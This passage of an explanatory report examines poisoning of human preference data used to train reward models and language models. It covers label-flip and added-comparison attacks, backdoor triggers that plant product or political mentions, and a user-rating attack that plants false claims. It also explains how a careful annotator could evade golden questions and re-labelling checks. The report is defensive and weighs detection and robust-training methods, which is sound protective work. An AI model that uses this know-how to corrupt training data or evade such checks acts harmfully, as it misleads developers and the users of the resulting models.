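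On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed new changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* that the same proposal would make it easier to bar healthcare providers suspected of fraud from Medicare. That would raise the penalty for a doctor's office that invents codes. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and none of the changes is final.

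## How many preference labels an annotator must corrupt

The effect of a false preference label depends on everyone else's labels, because training weighs them together, whereas a false diagnosis code brings an insurer one extra payment of a known size. Published attacks on preference data have used from about 90 to about 8,000 labels, and some later papers cite a 2025 theorem as evidence that an attacker needs a number proportional to the whole dataset. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the attackers could change and what they were trying to do.

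### Flips on a single pair

If annotators prefer memo style A to style B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the reward lead for A is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Flipping ten of the labels that favor A erases that lead, and flipping an eleventh puts B ahead. The number of flips needed to erase a lead is always half the difference between wins and losses. With 1,000 comparisons split in the same proportion, an attacker would have to flip 100 labels, so a larger dataset raises the number of labels needed, but the share stays at 10%.

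An attacker who can only add new comparisons needs more labels than one who can flip existing ones. A flip takes a win from A and gives it to B, while an addition only gives B a win, so erasing the same lead takes 20 invented comparisons. The difference grows with the win rate the attacker wants for B. Making B win 90% of the time takes 50 flipped labels or 500 added ones.

### Why labels on other items count

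This arithmetic leaves out any effect the rest of the dataset has on the two styles. Real reward models calculate a memo's reward from features, which are properties that many memos share, rather than storing a separate number for each memo. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

Suppose a reward model scores memos on a single feature, how firmly they recommend action, measured from 0 to 3. For a given set of pairs, the labels affect the trained weight only through the total firmness of the winning memos. Flipping a pair in which a memo scoring 3 beat one scoring 0 lowers that total by 3, as much as flipping three pairs in which the firmer memo won by 1. The memos' subject has no effect on the weight, so an annotator who wants firmer memos about shared addresses, but never gets one to rate, can prefer firm memos about late paperwork instead. This also makes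 memos about everything else firmer.

With many features, there is one such total for each, and the attacker must match all of them. Yang and colleagues prove a matching result for DPO, assuming a *log-linear* model, in which fixed features and adjustable weights determine the probability of each response. Under this assumption, flipping a given label changes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, by the same amount whatever the model's current weights. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose changes add up to the required totals. For large language models that adjust their own features during training, the size of the change from each flip generally varies as training goes on.

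This picture also gives a limit on what an attacker can do. Let G be the size of the total push that the attacker needs, B the size of the strongest single push, and μ the similarity in direction between the two most alike pushes (0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they lie along the same line). No attack with K flips can hit the target exactly if

G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

For a target that needs 50 times the strongest single push, this condition rules out any attack with fewer than 2,500 flips when μ is 0. It rules out only attacks with fewer than 154 flips when μ is 0.1, and fewer than 50 when μ is 1. Pushes in different directions add up to less than pushes in the same direction, so a varied dataset is harder to attack. But μ depends on the most similar pair in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate brings it close to 1, and most real preference datasets probably contain one. Even when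 the condition permits an attack of a given size, such an attack may not exist.

Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset by planting a set of flips, calculating the resulting target and checking whether the methods could recover the set. With 7 flips planted among 50 comparisons, both methods found all of them. This is good evidence that the search works, but little evidence of how few flips a harmful goal would take, because the researchers built the target from the flips.

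### The minimum number of flips

If different sets of labels produce the same reward model, an attacker can look for the cheapest set. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, turn this into a standard optimisation problem. They start from an existing attack, whose label changes form a list ζ₀, and search for another list ζ that

minimises Σ|ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φζ₀

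Each column of Φ holds the feature differences between the two responses in one comparison. Under the constraint, both lists change the feature totals equally, so training ends with the same reward. If there are many more comparisons than features, a great many lists satisfy the constraint.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of flips. Let p be the part of ζ₀ that affects the trained reward, which they find by projecting ζ₀ onto the directions that the features can express. Any equivalent attack must flip at least Σpᵢ² / max|pᵢ| labels. In the firmness example, the four pairs have differences of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the original attack flips the last three. Here p is (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the bound is 0.75/0.75, or one flip. Flipping only the pair with the difference of 3 meets this bound.

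The bound assumes that the features stay fixed, that the attacker knows the data, and that the attacker can change labels by fractions, as if shifting the proportion of annotators who prefer each response. Under these assumptions, attacking a reward model with a richer set of features never requires less label corruption. When training also adjusts the features, an attack can require much less corruption in the worst case for the defender, although Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic to describe real training.

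Kusaka and colleagues began their experiments on real language models with RankPoison, an early attack from *RLHFPoison* (2023) that makes a model write longer answers. RankPoison finds pairs in which the longer answer was rejected, discards those where a clean reward model scores the two answers very differently, and flips labels among the rest. They used it to flip 5% of the labels in two public datasets, trained three models with DPO, then repeated the training with the smaller set of flips.

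On HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, 5% is 8,040 labels. The more efficient attack used 20% to 30% fewer, which is still about 5,600 to 6,400. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 comparisons, the reduction was 8% to 13%. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features, the method did not reduce the number of labels needed.

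Flipping fewer labels on HH-RLHF also weakened the attack. Answers from Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, grew by 27% on average instead of 55%, and those from Llama-2-13b by 127% instead of 163%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the effect mostly persisted. Redundancy among labels therefore helps an attacker, but a change this broad still took thousands of flips, only slightly fewer than before.

### Making one response win

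Wu and colleagues studied an attacker with a much narrower goal, which is to make a reward model rate one particular response above or below the others. They trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for harmlessness, and chose to promote the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave a success rate of 100%, meaning that this response now scored at least as high as every response they compared it with.

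The selection method simply flips the labels of pairs in which the losing response resembles the target. It works so well here because the dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses. The target therefore has many near-copies, and a few dozen labels determine what the reward model learns about all of them. The result comes from a single training run because the experiment required a lot of compute.

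Wu and colleagues then trained language models against the corrupted reward models, this time with a randomly chosen target response. Without an attack, the model gave that response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were flipped. Full RLHF therefore offered little protection, although the smallest share of flipped labels reported here, 1%, is more than three times the share in the main result.

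Other kinds of data were harder to corrupt. With Amazon product reviews, corrupting 1% of labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and corrupting 5% gave 100%. For two of three simulated robots, flipping 10% of labels ranked the target behaviour above just over half of its rivals, and for the third, above about 90% of them. In Atari games, the best attack had a success rate close to 50% with 5% of labels corrupted. Accuracy on test data barely changed in most of these experiments, so a developer monitoring it would not have noticed the attack.

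An attacker's goal can also be broader than changing one response but narrower than instilling a general habit. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack on a reward model's judgment of safety across many prompts. The researchers identified internal features of the reward model that respond to safety, used them to choose which comparisons to corrupt, and flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels. The reward model became worse at judging safety, but at some of these flip rates its scores on ordinary chat stayed close to normal.

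### Added comparisons and backdoors

Suppliers of finished comparisons can write the responses as well as choose the labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), researchers had a language model write responses that resembled the preferred ones but mentioned a chosen name in a chosen tone, then added comparisons in which those responses were labeled as better.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually needs to control the prompts as well as the labels, because the trigger has to appear in training next to the behaviour it will later set off. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human feedback could plant "universal" backdoors in language models. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under two such attacks. Both added a short, ordinary-looking sentence to the end of some prompts as the trigger.

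One attack edited the preferred answers in 3% of HH-RLHF comparisons to mention a particular company or political subject. The other swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset, to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions whenever the trigger appeared. The second attack flips labels, but an annotator who can't edit prompts couldn't carry it out.

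The trigger's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four subjects, it raised the share of answers mentioning the planted name by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model, while in the Yi-1.5 family the increase was smaller for the larger model. The effect also depended on the name. In Llama-2-7b, the trigger raised the share of answers mentioning Tesla by only 4 points but the share mentioning Trump by 96.

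Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency f with which a model mentions the name rises in a straight line. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted line is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

This gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.25% when r is 1%, 4.5% when it is 3% and 79% when it is 5%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, so in this case Fu and colleagues' own equation seems not to support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially.

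The equation also doesn't set a safe limit. For Trump in the same model, the fitted line rises above 100%, which is impossible, before r reaches 3%, so it doesn't hold at high values. The wording of the trigger can matter more than the share of data poisoned. When Fu and colleagues replaced their ordinary trigger sentence with a phrase that looked out of place, the increase in mentions of Tesla in Llama-3-8b went from under 6 points to almost 94, still with 3% of the data poisoned.

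### Whether theory contradicts the experiments

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse an attacker who adds invented comparisons to an honest dataset. The attacker knows everything about the training and can construct a pair of responses with any difference in features. The attacker also has a very demanding goal, which is to bring the trained model close to a target policy that specifies how likely every response to every prompt should be.

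Nika and colleagues mostly prove an upper limit on the number of pairs an attacker needs to add. Adding pairs roughly in proportion to the honest data is always enough, and the attacker may need to add none if the honest data already favour the target. Yang and colleagues instead summarise the result as showing that the attacker must add a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) says more carefully that a large poisoned set "may be needed".

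They do prove a lower limit for DPO:

comparisons to add ≥ 2⌈(λ/2ξ)(D − √ε′)²⌉ − n

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, D is the distance from the starting model to the target, ε′ is the attacker's tolerance for error, n is the number of honest comparisons and ξ is a constant of about 0.28. The brackets mean rounding up. If λ is 1, D is 10 and the tolerance is negligible, an attacker with an empty dataset needs at least 360 comparisons. With 1,000 honest comparisons the formula gives −640, so it sets no useful minimum. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the limit still matters when the target is far from the starting model or the dataset is small. For the large datasets in the experiments above, it would matter only if λD² were also very large.

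| Study | What the attacker can do | Goal | What is trained | Amount of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Flip labels | Make one response win or lose | A 7-billion-parameter reward model, then RLHF | 0.3% for the reward model; 1–5% tested after RLHF |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Flip labels | Longer answers in general | Three language models, with DPO | 3.5–4.6%, down from 5% |
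| Fu and colleagues | Edit answers or swap labels, and add a trigger to prompts | Changed behaviour when the trigger appears | 22 language models, with DPO | 3% or 5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Flip labels | A chosen policy | DPO with fixed features | Depends on the target and the variety of the data |
| Nika and colleagues | Add comparisons | A chosen policy | RLHF and DPO with fixed features | Enough: roughly proportional to the honest data |

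These results are compatible. A fixed percentage of a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset, so "0.3% is enough" and "an attack proportional to the honest data is enough" could both be true of the same system. The attacks require very different numbers of corrupted labels because their goals differ. Wu and colleagues needed to change the score of one response, which depends mainly on comparisons involving its near-copies. If a developer adds a million comparisons about cooking, an attack on one answer about medicine probably gets no harder, although the share of corrupted labels falls. An attacker who wants to impose a whole policy must overcome all the honest data that disagree with it.

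In a simple count of labels for a single pair, flipping one label has the same effect as adding two. How much more an attacker gains from flipping than from adding is less clear beyond that case, because none of the five studies tests both with the same attack goal, dataset and model.

### What one annotator can reach

The attackers in these experiments mostly choose from the whole dataset, while an annotator can falsify only the comparisons that someone assigns to them. Suppose honest annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and one dishonest annotator, who judges a share s of the comparisons on that question, always picks B. A then wins (1 − s)p of the time, and loses its majority once

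s > 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest annotators are split 60 to 40, one person who labels just over a sixth of the comparisons can reverse the result. The share needed rises to three eighths at 80 to 20 and about 44% at 90 to 10. These figures ignore the help an attacker gets from shared features, so the real thresholds may be lower. Robust training may raise them, but a defender shouldn't rely on that without testing it.

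An annotator's influence on a topic depends on their share of the labels for that topic. Someone who supplies 2% of all the labels in the benefits office may have rated half of the memos about a rare type of claim, and the reward model will then largely reflect that person's opinion on such claims. The same applies to members of the public who can only vote on answers, except that one person may vote from many accounts.

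Assigning pairs to annotators at random helps limit what any one of them can corrupt. If 20 annotators share a dataset equally, each will receive on average only four or five of the 90 or so pairs that the smallest attack on a single response would flip. This doesn't guarantee protection, though. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and change only part of the data for the robots and Atari games, the attack's success fell quite slowly as that part shrank.

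One person would find it much harder to change the model's general habits. To flip 5% of the labels, as in the experiments on longer answers, one of those 20 annotators would have to flip every label they produced. Even that would be weaker than the published attack, which flips the most useful 5% of labels in the entire dataset. Someone who only chooses between responses can't plant the kind of backdoor that Fu and colleagues tested, but annotators who also write the prompts, as they do in some projects, could.

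For planning, the benefits office can reasonably assume that one annotator can decide a closely contested question on any topic where they supply about a sixth of the labels, but can shift the model's general style only by falsifying most of their work or cooperating with others. The office can calculate each annotator's share of the labels on a topic from its assignment log if the log records each memo's subject and rater.

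## Finding corrupted labels and limiting the harm they do

An office that knows how many labels a dishonest annotator would have to flip still needs to find out which annotator is flipping them. Most preference labels have no right answer, so the checks below have to be indirect, and nearly all of them work better against careless annotators than against careful liars.

### Questions with known answers

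The easiest check is to hide a few pairs with known answers, called golden questions, among each annotator's ordinary work. At the benefits office, one memo in a pair might state the claimant's rent correctly while the other is off by a factor of ten. An annotator who prefers the second memo either didn't read them both or answered dishonestly.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a golden question needs an answer that nearly all honest people would give and must look like any other item. They find candidates by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's preference matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared golden questions with a common survey check,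 an item that tells the reader to pick the first option. Results on the golden questions better predicted how accurately someone had labelled everything else.

Experts should still confirm the answers to the golden questions, because a reward model trained on flipped labels can give wrong answers with high confidence. Honest annotators would then be penalised for disagreeing with those answers.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of golden questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides, so 100 questions for 10,000 labels. Those 100 questions take up about 1% of the labelling time. Someone also has to write new ones, because annotators start to recognise questions that repeat from a small pool.

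Someone who flips 5% of labels at random would get about five of those 100 questions wrong, with less than a 1% chance of getting them all right. But an attacker who flips only the labels on memos about shared addresses will pass every time if no golden question concerns a shared address. Golden questions are obvious by design, so a careful attacker can also pass by labeling every obvious pair correctly. This weakens the attack, because a false label on an obvious pair moves the reward model most.

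When an annotator's bonus depends on test questions, adding more questions has a limited benefit. A diligent annotator is almost sure to pass a long test, and so can put in less effort until the pass mark is close again. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, because of this, the randomness in who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, whereas the error of an ordinary statistical test would shrink exponentially. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts this randomness by a little more than half.

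### Second opinions

Suppose 200 annotators label equal numbers of pairs, and two of them always record the opposite of what they think. Honest judges disagree with each other on 25% of pairs. If a trusted judge re-labels a random sample of everybody's work, the judge will disagree with honest annotators 25% of the time and with the two culprits 75% of the time. Overall disagreement is then

0.99 × 25% + 0.01 × 75% = 25.5%

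To detect that half-point rise with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the office needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.255 × 0.745)) / 0.005]²

or about 46,600 re-labels. Even this assumes that the office knows the honest rate is exactly 25%. A slightly harder batch of claims could produce the same rise, and a positive result would not identify anyone.

Counting disagreements separately for each annotator works far better. The office re-labels 20 items from each person, 4,000 in all, and flags anyone with 12 or more disagreements. This catches each dishonest annotator with probability 0.96 and raises about 0.2 false alarms across the 198 honest ones.

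| Annotator | Expected disagreement | Chance of 12 or more in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with typical views | 25% | 0.09% |
| Flips 5% of items | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Guesses on every item | 50% | 25% |
| Honest, but shares the judge's view only half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Flips every item | 75% | 96% |

The check fails in the second row. If the culprits flip only 5% of their items, all on one topic, a random sample of 20 will usually contain at most one flipped item, and the rule is barely more likely to flag them than anyone else. Distinguishing 27.5% from 25% with the same 5% test and 80% power would take about 1,900 re-labels per annotator, or 380,000 in total, and would also flag about ten innocent people.

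The check works again if the office samples by topic. If that topic makes up 5% of the work, the culprits are flipping every label in it, so re-labelling 20 of each person's items on that topic restores the 0.96 probability of catching each culprit. The office probably doesn't know which topic to choose. Covering 20 equally large topics would take 80,000 re-labels and produce about four false alarms, and each person must have labelled at least 400 items to supply 20 on every topic. Starting with the topics where somebody stands to gain takes fewer re-labels.

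Catching careless work is harder than catching a constant liar. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers a share η of the items properly and guesses the rest. The chance that an expert agrees with a label is then (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how closely the preferences of the two align. In the example above c is 0.5, which gives 75% agreement for a careful annotator and 50% for one who only guesses. (A constant flipper corresponds to η = −1, which the model does not allow, because it covers laziness and not malice.)

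On three real datasets with many close calls, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who sometimes guesses. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that would take so much expert time that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

Their cheaper alternative is to show annotators some items twice and count how often they contradict themselves. This requires no expert, and people with unusual tastes pass as easily as anyone else. But people who lie consistently also pass, so the test is good at finding guessers but nearly useless against deliberate manipulation.

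### Tracing a bad score to its labels

Sometimes the first sign of trouble is one strange result, such as a very high reward for a memo that recommends a fraud interview over €30. An *influence function* estimates which labels produced that result, without retraining the model once for each label. For a label d and any quantity f that depends on the model, the estimate is

influence of d on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

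The last term, the gradient of the training loss on d, measures how this label pushes the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move in response, and ∇f measures how that movement changes f. If f is the memo's reward, the labels with the largest positive influence raised it most.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, measured how much each label influenced the reward model's error on a small trusted set. A positive influence means that the label made the model worse by the standard of the trusted judges. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.6% of the labels so that the longer answer won. A flipped label had a higher influence than an untouched one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 60%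 for detectors based on distance or uncertainty. When the flips favoured flattery instead, the influence method scored 71%.

Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original data, with no labels flipped. Of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence, people judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. A reviewer who checks the most harmful labels first would therefore find errors more than three times as fast as one who checks labels at random. But automatically reversing all 100 would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong.

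As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough. Preparing 100,000 training comparisons took about 11 hours of computing, and the influence calculation then took a minute and a half. The trusted set has to resemble the training data, though. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. It also has to target the suspected fault. They caught the bias towards length with a trusted set in which the better answers were short. A trusted set with no memos about shared addresses will do little to reveal flipped labels on that topic. Adding up the influence of each annotator's labels should help show whether the harm comes from one person.

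### Filters that look for unusual data

Anomaly filters are appealing because they need no trusted labels. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested several. The attacker trained a clean model, used it to select the pairs whose reversal should disrupt DPO most, then flipped those pairs and added a trigger to their prompts. Choosing pairs this way cut the share of data needed for a backdoor from 4–5% to about 0.5%.

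The filters came mostly from research on image classifiers, and they did badly with 5% of the data poisoned:

- Spectral filtering looks for examples whose internal representations stand apart from the rest. The poisoned pairs did not stand apart.
- Clustering the training gradients produced some clusters made up mainly of poison, but these held only one to five examples each.
- Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss missed most of the poison, however the attacker had chosen it.
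- Removing examples with low loss caught about 60% of the pairs that the attacker had selected by DPO score, but did poorly against pairs selected at random or by gradient.

A defender would not know which selection method the attacker had used, so even the partial success is hard to use. Comparing every prompt with the original request is a simpler defence against this backdoor, because the trigger is extra text. It does not help against plain label flips. Keeping the choice of base model secret may also help a little, since the most damaging pairs differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

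### Training that tolerates some false labels

If the office can't find the false labels, it can try to limit their effect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats corrupted labels as rare outliers and estimates them together with the reward, using a penalty that keeps the number of outliers small. This method provably recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That condition fails if two in every 200 people are dishonest, because the number of false labels then grows in proportion to the dataset.

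*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, describes a blunter defense. The defender assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels, and scores each pair by how much flipping its label would change the training gradient. The score depends on the two responses and not on which was labeled as preferred, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot alter it. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels were flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

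With N pairs in total, and δ the highest score among those that remain, any K flips leave the training gradient within

(bias from deleting honest data) + Kδ/(N − K)

of its value on clean data. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores. Without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N. The paper's own ceiling on the first term, calculated from the scores, is (Kδ + S)/N, which is already at least as large. The bound therefore favours trimming only if the deleted pairs would have taught the model much the same as the rest, and checking that requires the clean labels that the defender lacks. The paper itself says that its theorem does not rank the methods.

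The experiments used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The measure was KL divergence from a model trained on clean labels, where zero means identical behaviour. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. But this is the ideal case for Trim-K, because it deleted exactly the 48,000 pairs that the attacker had flipped.

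A harder test was a targeted attack, in which the attacker chose which labels to flip to steer the model towards a particular policy. All the methods compared also penalised moving away from the starting model. The penalty alone gave 0.1296. Adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.1176, a 9.3% improvement, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead lowered it to 0.1232, a 4.9% improvement.

The defender also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the office throws away uncorrupted data. At attack sizes below 20–30%, the bias from the defence could outweigh the harm from the attack, and an attack on a single response can succeed at far less than 1%. The proofs and main tests also assume a log-linear model with fixed features. The experiments on nonlinear models are preliminary and cover only small ones. A benefits office worried about two annotators in 200 would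 probably do better to spend its money on re-labelling.

### Learning the error rates from a few clean labels

A reference set allows a more precise correction. Suppose annotators record 10% of good memos as bad and 20% of bad memos as good. If they record 55% of memos as good, the true share of good memos is (0.55 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.20), or 50%. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to training, with error rates that vary from one response to another.

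Let μ be the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν the chance that a bad response gets a good one. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the usual training losses for a good and a bad label, CleanRM replaces the loss for a recorded "good" with

[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

and uses the mirror image for a recorded "bad". Averaged over the random errors, the result equals the loss on the true labels. This holds only if μ and ν are correct and add up to less than 1.

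CleanRM estimates both error rates by training a second small model to predict them from the content of a response. It adjusts this model until the corrected labels and their responses, taken together, match the clean set as closely as possible. Matching the labels alone would not be enough, because the overall share of good labels could be correct even if the individual corrections were wrong.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

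| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Language models trained against these reward models also improved. Qwen3-8B's safety score on the HarmBench test was 0.665 with ordinary training and 0.794 with CleanRM.

These are good results against noise, but the researchers simulated the errors at random, with rates that depended on another model's scores, and didn't test an attacker trying to defeat the correction. An attacker who supplies every label on a rare topic and flips them all raises both μ and ν to 1 for that topic, which breaks the condition that they add up to less than 1. The clean 5% may contain few or no examples of that topic. CleanRM learns from ratings of single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave the extension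 to pairwise comparisons for future work.

### Paying people to tell the truth

*Peer prediction* tries to prevent false labels by paying each annotator according to how their answers relate to those of others. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases the payment on comparisons with a third item, because rewarding agreement alone would encourage people to guess the popular answer. Suppose an annotator reports that memo A is better than memo B, while one peer compares B with a third memo, C, and another compares C with A. The annotator earns 2 units if the peers chose C over B and A over C, loses 2 if both chose the other way, and otherwise gets nothing.

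Someone who prefers A to B should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If C has a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A, an honest report earns 0.4 units on average and a false one loses 0.4. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best response when everyone else is honest, for a broad family of preference models that includes Bradley–Terry. The incentive still favored honest reports on real data about sushi and music preferences, which did not fit the assumptions perfectly. The office may need up to six times as many comparisons to form the necessary triples.

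The proof assumes that annotators care only about their pay. In this example, a bribe of more than 0.8 units per label makes lying profitable again. If all the annotators agree to reverse every label, they earn the same as if all were honest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees concern average scores and may fail when pay is not proportional to the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold. They offer a stronger rule for questions with two possible answers.

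Annotators who care how the trained model behaves may lie about their preferences to influence it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that one such person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can ever gain by lying. They prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

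One compromise is to fit a separate reward model for each annotator and take the median weight on each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If four annotators give firmness weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a fifth claims −50, the mean is about −9 but the median is 0.9. Under further assumptions about the features and the available policies, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator labels more items. The method requires no payments, but every annotator has to label enough varied items for a reliable individual estimate.

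### Honest minorities who look like attackers

A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, and most of the checks above have a similar problem. In the re-labelling example, suppose ten of the honest annotators agree with the trusted judge only half the time, perhaps because they have claimed benefits themselves. The rule would flag 2.5 of them on average, compared with 1.9 culprits. If the office deleted the work of everyone flagged, it would on average discard the work of more honest annotators than culprits.

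*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found this pattern in tests of three common methods for removing spam from subjective labels. Most spammers had label distributions like those of good annotators, and spammers were often less random than honest people, for example because they repeated the same answer. Under most methods, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinion without improving spam detection. The methods worked best when they removed very few people.

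Filtering out annotators can also change many of the final labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues regard much of what was removed as noise, since people often answer without having a real opinion. Even if they are right, whoever sets the cut-off for inconsistency has considerable power over what the model learns, and that person could be the manipulator.

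Some methods try to model the disagreement instead of deleting it. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates spam from systematic differences between groups of annotators. In simulations it recovered most of the true labels, but it was less accurate for the minority group, and its accuracy for that group fell by a further 4.2% on average as spam rose from zero to 25%. Some items had too few minority annotators. Ordinary labelling projects with three people per item have the same shortage. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that a two-to-one split in such projects could reflect a real difference in values or one person misreading the text.

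A flag is therefore a good reason to collect more labels before discarding any. The office can give the disputed memos to several people who have a similar background to the flagged annotator but no contact with that person. If they independently make the same choices, an honest minority view is the more likely explanation.

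## Ratings and votes from ordinary users

Golden questions and re-labelling work because the benefits office hires its annotators and decides what each of them sees. It has no such control over the public. Suppose the office puts a chat assistant on its website to explain the rules to claimants, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Anyone can use it, and users choose which questions to ask and which answers to rate. They can also come back the next day under another name.

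### How a thumbs-up changes a model

A thumbs-up is a feedback signal but not a preference label, because nobody compared two answers. Some developers train a second model to predict the ratings and use it like a reward model. Others train the assistant directly on the rated answers, for example with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO minimises

1 − σ( f · β · [r(x, y) − z(x)] )

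Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before, z is how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when an upvoted answer becomes more likely or a downvoted one becomes less likely. The formula doesn't check one user's rating against another's. Opposing ratings cancel out only if they concern similar answers to similar questions.

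*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers considered ratings from ordinary users fairly safe. They expected one person's odd ratings to be outweighed by everyone else's. Earlier research also suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge. Finally, users seem unable to put their own words into the training data because they can rate only what the model has written, although they can influence what it writes through their prompts.

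### How one user can plant a claim

In the attack that Hilel and colleagues tested, a user writes prompts that lead the model to sometimes state a false claim and sometimes say something harmless. The user upvotes the false claim and downvotes the harmless response. After the developer next trains on user ratings, the model is more likely to make the false claim to people who ask ordinary questions.

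The main experiment used Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. The planted claim described an invented animal. The researchers gave the model questions with two possible answers and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the planted answer. The rate was 5% before the attack (the paper also prints this figure as 0.05%) and 51% afterwards. It rose to 65% when the attacker's requests also included the question that later users would ask, and to 97% when the attacker could write directly into the training data. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a developer who monitored only such tests would have missed the attack.

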